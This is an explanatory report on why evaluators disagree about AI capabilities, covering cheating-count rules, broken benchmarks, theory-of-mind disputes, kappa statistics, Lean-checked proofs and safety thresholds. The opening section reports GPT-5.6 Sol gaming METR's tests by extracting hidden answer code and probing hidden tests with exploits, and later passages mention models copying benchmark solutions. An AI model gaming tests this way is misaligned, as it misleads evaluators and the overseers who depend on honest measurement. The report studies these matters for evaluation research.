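### Rival scoring rules

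In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same set of runs and differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what hidden tests would check. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

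To see how much the counting rule can matter, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 6 and fails 6 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 8.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 6 of 20, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 6 of 12, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
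| Count as success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, the model's 50% time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to them under the second and longer under the third.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants to know how often the model will do the work as instructed. But this rule may underestimate the model's skill, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with skill at software engineering when it showed skill at defeating tests. A security agency would want to know about that skill too, but would want it reported separately.

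Discarding the runs most closely matches Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, which sets aside outputs that weren't attempts at the task. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, but far above Opus 4.6 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

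### Faulty tests

An evaluator who trusts a benchmark may disagree with one who has checked its questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. The audit found faults in at least 59% of them.

About a third of the audited problems had tests that required details missing from the problem description. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't mention, so a working solution with a different name fails. Another 19% had tests for features that weren't in the description. One such problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a software change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

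These faults lower scores, but the audit also found evidence of memorisation, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning referred to the parameter from a later release of the software. Memorisation could therefore raise a model's score while bad tests lowered it. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether models or the benchmark had reached a limit.

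OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too and retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be.

The best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is above the roughly 70% that a model would get by solving only the sound tasks. Even a model that solved all of those would need to pass at least 56 tasks that the agents called broken, or 105 by the engineers' count, to reach that score. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the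 benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain such errors. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, from mathematicians, and companies have compared their models on it since late 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier began with 50 problems and now has 43. On a 50-problem tier, each wrong answer in the key can change a model's score by two percentage points, so small differences between models on the original version deserve little weight.

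Even after a test's answers are corrected, evaluators can disagree about a model's results if they don't agree on what the test is meant to measure. Figures in the review by Bean and colleagues imply that only about four in ten benchmarks had a stated and uncontested definition of what they measured. Most of the others could lead to disagreements like the one over AGI, although these attract less attention when the benchmark is obscure.

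### Different test conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%.

The gap is too large to be luck, but it doesn't prove either figure was wrong. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public model was different and smaller. TechCrunch noted at the time that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure close to Epoch's.

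A customer choosing a model in April 2025 needed the 10% figure, while the 25% figure was more useful to an official who wanted to know what OpenAI could do inside the company. Outside evaluators can't reproduce a score like the 25% without the same model, harness and computing budget, so they can't easily tell whether a company has exaggerated or has elicited its model's abilities better than anyone else.

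Journalists can create this kind of disagreement by accident. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had included the comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol that mixed scores from two harnesses.

### Who did the work, and whether it was finished

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

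Both accounts could be true. Anthropic said that Claude had helped, and a model can help by finding the central idea or by tidying up somebody else's. If the group's findings already contained the discovery, Claude's answer would be like a sum that a model gets right because the answer is in the prompt. If the group supplied only observations and Claude explained them, Claude would deserve much more credit. To tell which happened, evaluators would need a full record of what the researchers told Claude and when, and ideally a second attempt by a model that hasn't seen the group's work.

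People can agree on who did the work and still disagree about whether it amounts to the capability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

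Someone who thinks of AI research mainly as writing code and running experiments could cite this study as evidence that the agents can do it, while someone who thinks research must produce a finding that specialists accept could cite it as evidence that they can't. If capabilities are classed as absent, partial or robust, "partial" fits well here. However, two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which made them unusually well informed but perhaps less open to a different approach.

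### A scientific dispute: do language models have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one such task, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". A girl who has never seen inside reads the label, and the child is asked what the girl thinks is in the bag. To answer correctly, the child has to keep the girl's belief separate from the truth.

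In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models solved more than 90% of theory of mind tasks. The version he published the next year, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, was much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks included a story about a false belief, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all 16 prompts across these eight stories correctly to get credit for the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. Two models from the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20%, and older ones solved none.

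A model that chose at random between two answers would have about one chance in 65,000 of solving a task, so guessing can't explain these results. But all-or-nothing scores like this one magnify the difference between models. If success on each prompt is independent, a model that scores 20% gets about 90% of prompts right, and one that scores 75% gets about 98% right.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, answered the first version within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered small details in the stories so that the correct answer changed. In one, the bag was transparent, so the girl could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still said she believed it contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when the story said she couldn't read the label. Ullman concluded that evaluators should be sceptical by default and that striking failures should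 count for more than a high average.

Kosinski's conclusion can be set out as an argument.

1. Children who reliably pass false-belief tasks with suitable controls have a theory of mind.
2. GPT-4 passes such tasks about as reliably as six-year-olds do.
3. If a child and a machine pass the same tasks equally reliably, we should draw the same conclusion about both.
4. So GPT-4 has a theory of mind, or something that works like one.

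Ullman rejects the third premise because a language model was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of the test, while a child who passes has not read them. His altered stories were also evidence against the second premise for GPT-3.5, though the true-belief stories in Kosinski's published version partly answer that objection. A defender of Kosinski would reject Ullman's rule that a few failures outweigh many successes, because a model that fails the story about the transparent bag may have misunderstood something about bags, and people with a theory of mind also make careless mistakes.

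Later studies used more tasks. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, 2023) tested 15 models on six sets of tasks and found some theory of mind ability, but it wasn't robust and seemed to depend on shortcuts. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, but Llama 2 seemed to do better than people on that task.

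Both of the faux pas results turned out to be misleading. GPT-4 chose correctly when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, so it had been avoiding a definite answer rather than misunderstanding the stories. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story, and that answer was right for every faux pas. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that models could usually say whether a character knew something, such as that a can of crisps had gone mouldy, but were much worse at predicting what the character would do next.

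More data has not brought the sides together, partly because they disagree about what the tests are supposed to show. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, uses two invented programs to distinguish the positions. One uses a table of observations to look up how far an object falls, and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Two scientists can accept both scores and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One who thinks performance constitutes understanding will choose the first, while one who thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding can look inside both programs and choose the second.

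The table of observations is a small version of a 1981 thought experiment in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult by retrieving answers its programmers had prepared in advance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent. They propose treating retrieval as the null hypothesis about a language model, the explanation that evidence must rule out, and argue that language models do more than retrieve. Ullman starts from a similar assumption. Someone who starts from the opposite one can look at the same mixed results and conclude that the model has the ability but sometimes fails to use it.

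Ullman returned to the question with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). They say that researchers still disagree despite the growing number of tests, and that a major reason is that they haven't made clear whether a model should match human behaviour or the computations behind it. There is good evidence that GPT-4 had much of the ability by the behavioural standard, with gaps, but these tests can't establish whether it used the same computations as people, because they observe only behaviour. The studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the particular failures they found are a poor guide to current models. For someone worried that a model could deceive people, the behavioural question is the urgent one, because a model that predicts beliefs well can exploit them regardless of how it makes its predictions.

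### Measuring how far evaluators agree

A high percentage of agreement can hide a serious dispute. Suppose two evaluators read records of 100 tests and mark whether a capability is present in each. Each evaluator marks it present in 10 tests, but only 5 of those are the same. They therefore agree on 90% of the tests, even though they disagree on 10 of the 15 in which at least one of them found the capability.

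| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: absent | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same verdict in 90 cases out of 100. But two people who each marked 10 cases at random would agree that a case was present 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and absent 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the evaluators achieved:

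κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each evaluator had instead marked 50 cases as present and they had agreed on 45 of those, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. This matters for new and rare capabilities because they will be absent from most cases, so evaluators can agree about nearly all cases while disagreeing about the ones worth reporting. In the first example, at least one evaluator marked the capability as present in 15 cases, and they agreed on a third of these.

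In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. The agents and their supervisor judged 200 of these to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be broken. Even if the 249 included all of the 200, the two reviews would have agreed on 237 tasks, or 83%, and kappa would be only 0.51. They also disagreed about causes. The engineers' most common complaint was tests that checked too little, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI reports 4.1% for the agents.

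Kappa doesn't show why evaluators disagree. In the earlier example, the company's team found 4 of the 40 mismatches with one attempt at each, and the outside team found 35 with twenty attempts at each. If the 35 included the 4, kappa would be 0.03, close to chance, although neither team had misread a single result. A high kappa doesn't show that the evaluators are right either, because two people who rely on the same faulty answer key can agree perfectly on the wrong verdict.

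### Interests and earlier commitments

Companies gain from claims that their models are powerful. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised another 400,000 Nvidia processors in the same message, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had already claimed AGI before Astra existed. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his working definition then was an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

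The same companies can also gain from a finding that a model lacks a capability. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for more protection, so it has a reason to stop testing early or to define the capability in a way that is hard to meet. METR evaluated Sol and concluded that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the text before METR published it. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

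It can be hard even to tell whether a company's interests favour claiming AGI. OpenAI once had a reason to claim it, because its revenue-sharing payments under its agreement with Microsoft would then have ended. Tech Trenches notes that the companies removed this condition in April 2026, about four months before Brockman's announcement, and suggests considering the two events together. But the change removed a reason to announce AGI, though it may also have made the term easier to use, since the contract no longer depended on it.

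OpenAI's audits are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems when it announced o3's score, so there was good reason to want an independent test. It also declared SWE-bench Verified unreliable when a competitor's model was among the leaders. But it published examples of the faults that anyone could check, reported that its own model was among those that had memorised answers, and later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark.

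Even evaluators with no product to sell may have a public position to defend. Before Astra's release, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world. When ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of its games, he called this "extraordinarily vindicating". Both men could treat Astra as confirmation of what they already thought. Marcus also complained that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra and sceptics had not. If that is right, the first reports came mainly from people inclined to be impressed, while critics had to judge a system they hadn't yet used.

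## Settling a disputed capability, or acting before it is settled

Evaluators who have taken a public position are unlikely to change their minds because of one more score. They are more likely to accept a result if they agreed beforehand how to obtain it and who would judge it. Mathematicians, governments and companies have tried several such procedures on AI systems. Most take weeks or months, but a developer that suspects its new model is dangerous has to choose precautions much sooner.

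### Criteria fixed before the test

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They had already solved the problems but kept the solutions secret until the challenge ended about a week later, so a model could not have memorised them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* called the challenge perhaps the most robust test so far of whether language models can do mathematical research.

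OpenAI attempted all ten problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI concluded after hearing from experts that at least five of its attempts were probably right, but that one it had been confident about was wrong. The rules barred mathematical help from people. OpenAI said its researchers had supervised the model only lightly but had sometimes prompted it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the prompts contributed.

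The mathematicians chose the problems in advance but set no passing score. Five correct proofs out of ten would impress someone who expected none but disappoint someone who thinks a mathematician should know which of her own proofs are right. To avoid that argument, the two sides would have had to agree on the passing score as well as the problems.

The two teams that tested for mismatches between filters and servers could have done this. Suppose they had agreed to allow twenty attempts at each of the forty pairs of programs, and to say that the model has the capability if it finds at least half of the mismatches. The outside team's 35 out of 40 would have settled the matter for both. They would have argued about the number of attempts before either team knew which number helped its case, although the result would not have shown that twenty was the right one.

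### Outside graders

Someone also has to mark the answers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. People had to read the proofs from OpenAI's model because it had worked without any tools, including the proof-checking software Lean, as Asher (2025) told other Lean users in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*. Only Google DeepMind's score was official, because OpenAI had relied on former medallists to mark its proofs.

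Official marking establishes that the proofs were good, but not how the company produced them. The olympiad's president cautioned that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the AI companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were reproducible. Judging what a model can do reliably requires knowing all three. Olympiad problems also have known solutions, which makes marking much easier than judging a proof of something nobody has proved before.

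Government testers can examine a model directly instead of relying on answers the company submits. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the American institute's cybersecurity tests, the model solved 32.5% of challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. The British institute found it ahead on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, by 36% to 29%.

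These results don't contradict each other, because each institute used its own challenges. The gap the Americans found would amount to one challenge in a set of 40. But the institutes had no common set of tasks and no rule for combining their scores, so they ended their joint test with two separate measurements and didn't reach a shared conclusion about whether the new model was better at hacking. They could have learned more about the difference by running each other's challenges.

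### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can do part of the judging. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, unless the kernel has a fault.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They claimed progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14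 others.

None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the majority that still lack a Lean proof.

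A Lean proof can be flawless and still not prove what the paper claims. Suppose a paper says that every even number has some property, but the code states this only for multiples of four. The kernel will rightly accept the proof, and a reader who hears that the paper was "checked in Lean" will think the property was proved for every even number. A mistaken definition is just as misleading. If no object fits the definition, every statement about all such objects is automatically true, so proving one shows nothing about the objects the paper meant to describe.

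Both kinds of mistake are easy to overlook when a model has written the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that readers should run some tests on AI-written code before trusting it, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the post saying that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

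OpenAI's most famous result had a similar problem. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably sound, but mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

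Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found them in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Scientific American describes a less extreme case, in which the key step of a proof by Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Even if all the proofs in these cases are correct, they are weaker evidence of original mathematics than they first seemed.

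Deciding what the model can do takes much less work than checking every manuscript. Subtracting the 38 cases leaves about 250 theorems whose code states the main result. If further tests confirmed only a tenth of these as correct and new, that would still be about 25 theorems, and nobody could reasonably deny that the model sometimes does original mathematics.

It is harder to say how often the model succeeds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 in the release are about 9% of these, compared with a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so 9% isn't the model's success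 rate. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders also can't repeat the attempts, because the model isn't public and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results.

Checking takes specialists a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. OpenAI had made checking easier in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have released the verified manuscripts first in October too. That would have given mathematicians a smaller and better set to argue about, though they would have heard about the other results later.

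### Expert panels

A panel can consider questions that software can't, such as whether a theorem is the one people wanted. What the panel has agreed to do matters. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish its results. The group reportedly did not endorse the results themselves, though readers could easily assume that it did.

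Another panel did take on checking a proof. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which means putting a theory physicists already rely on into a sound mathematical form. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it. They later published the Lean code with an assessment.

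*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, replies that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes one such form unless the solver also establishes further properties, and the post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The post is hostile to OpenAI and to the panel, but anyone with the right training can check its argument against the prize rules. If the argument is correct, the physicists' assessment and the Lean check of the proof could both be right while the public is wrong about what the model achieved.

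Microsoft and OpenAI planned to give a panel a much vaguer question. In October 2025 they agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim before OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could end. But they didn't announce who would be on the panel or what evidence it would require. The companies stopped tying the payments to AGI in April 2026, before OpenAI had declared it, so the panel never had a claim to verify.

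### Agreement in place of the fact

The Forecasting Research Institute faces the same vagueness when it asks people to predict AGI, because a forecasting question eventually needs a clear answer. It therefore asks its panel when most panel members will agree that AGI exists. It can settle the question by polling them, without having to verify AGI directly.

However, the arrival of AGI and the panel's agreement that it has arrived can be years apart. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by a certain year. If it does, there is a 60% chance that most of the panel will agree by then, and if it doesn't, there is a 2% chance that they will wrongly agree. The chance of agreement by that year is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 31%. Anyone who reads this as the chance of AGI itself would underestimate that chance by 19 percentage points.

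Agreement can still be good evidence. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge it independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But experts on AI read the same announcements and rely on many of the same benchmarks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single expert. In the virology survey, for example, at least half of the respondents guessed a date that was years too late.

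A vote works better for settling what a word means. In 2006 astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, without learning anything new about Pluto. Much of the dispute about AGI is also about the word's meaning, so a panel's agreement could settle how people use it. A vote can't settle whether a model can find mismatches between filters and servers, because a model that finds them could help attackers for a year while the panel remained divided.

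### Thresholds written in advance

Many companies have therefore committed to act on certain capabilities before anyone else agrees that they exist. A capability threshold is a level of capability, written down in advance, at which a developer or a law requires some action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in the safety policies of nine out of twelve companies. Companies usually derive them from a threat model, a plausible account of how a model could lead to severe harm.

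Developers word their thresholds differently, and the differences could matter. A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that helped novices make a pathogen but not spread it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

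Neither company's wording specifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". One possible threshold is doubling the share of novices who complete the laboratory work. The trial of 153 novices neither showed that models gave that much help nor ruled it out.

Many tests are too small or too unlike real use to show whether a model's true level of capability is above or below a threshold. After such a test, two companies could agree on the results and still act differently. A company that takes precautions only after someone shows that the model has crossed the threshold would release it, while one that requires its evaluators to rule out a crossing would take precautions. A larger trial would give a more precise answer, but it wouldn't correct for weak elicitation.

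### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it had planned for models past the CBRN-3 threshold, though it said it had not determined that Opus 4 was past it. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, but couldn't for Opus 4. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Such a result makes it hard to say with confidence that the model gives no significant help, even though a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out, as the later laboratory trial made clear.

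OpenAI went further with Astra and eventually reached a verdict. Under its policy, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

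On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. It published no scores. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. This was urgent because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm during the development of a Critical model, even one the company never plans to release, whereas a model at the lower "High" level needs them before release.

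The evidence was still "preliminary" on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a widely used engine for running web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

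Experts then watched Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in real, well-defended software, and this kind of evidence can show that a model has a capability.

It is less clear that the published evidence meets the threshold's exact wording. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described only the browser, operating system and V8 engine. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president saying that Astra can do this "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than "without human intervention". OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. Either way, it took more precautions because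 it read the threshold generously.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that AI had not led to a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. AI's effect on that pace is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the research would have gone without it.

When tests can't settle whether a model has a capability, companies have sometimes asked their staff. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill that those tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher. The median employee thought the model made them twice as productive.

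Making people twice as productive at some tasks doesn't double the speed of research. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work goes four times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.6. For a factor of 2, AI would have to do that half instantly. So the employees' estimate is compatible with Anthropic's later finding.

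A survey is weak evidence for ruling anything out, though. Even if the 16 were a random sample of similar staff, zero out of 16 is consistent with up to 17% of all such staff disagreeing. People also misjudge their own speed, as the programmers did who thought AI was helping when it slowed them down. Employees know more than outsiders about how the model performs on real research, but they also have an interest in the company's release plans. Finding no acceleration of the size the survey asked about doesn't rule out a smaller one, or one that started too recently to count as sustained.

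### When to act without a verdict

How likely a capability has to be before a developer should act on it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let q be the probability that the model has the capability. Let C<sub>false</sub> be the loss from treating the capability as present when it is absent, and C<sub>miss</sub> the loss from treating it as absent when it is present, both measured relative to making the right decision.

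If the developer treats the capability as present, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C<sub>false</sub>. If it treats the capability as absent, the expected cost is qC<sub>miss</sub>. It should therefore treat the capability as present when

(1 − q)C<sub>false</sub> < qC<sub>miss</sub>

Adding qC<sub>false</sub> to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

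q > C<sub>false</sub>/(C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Treat the capability as present above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is a 1/21 probability, or about 5%, that the capability is present. When a developer following this rule acts, it will usually think the capability is probably absent.

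The rule also gives the detection rate a test needs before a model's failure on it justifies skipping precautions. The engineer who thought there was a 50% chance that her model could find mismatches could skip precautions after a score of zero only if her test had a detection rate of at least 95%. With the test that had a 30% detection rate, she should still take precautions. If her initial estimate had been 10%, a detection rate of 55% would have been enough.

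Less effective safeguards raise the cut-off. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 21 units of harm if the capability is present. A developer that wrongly leaves them out saves 1 and loses 21, a net loss of 20, so the cut-off is about 4.8%. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the net loss would be 9.5 and the cut-off would rise to about 9.5%. The right response to weak safeguards may be a stronger measure, such as delaying the release, which has its own costs and therefore its own cut-off.

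Some of the harm from a false alarm falls on users. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Its two announcements give neither a probability that Astra was Critical nor an estimate of this disruption, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI acted too early or too late by this rule. If companies published these numbers, outsiders could at least debate them.

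### Objections to acting on suspicion

A low cut-off will produce many false alarms. If a developer raises an alarm about ten models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine will be false, and people may ignore the tenth. C<sub>false</sub> should include this harm. If lost attention doubles the harm from a false alarm from 1 to 2, while the harm from a miss stays at 20, the cut-off rises from about 5% to 9%. That is a reason to raise fewer alarms, but false alarms would have to do much more harm to justify waiting for proof.

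Many precautions also don't depend on public attention. For example, OpenAI could restrict Astra inside the company without persuading anyone. Developers can keep their announcements credible by following up on them, as OpenAI did 25 days after it first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that says "cannot rule out" about every model and never reports what it later found will give people good reason to stop paying attention.

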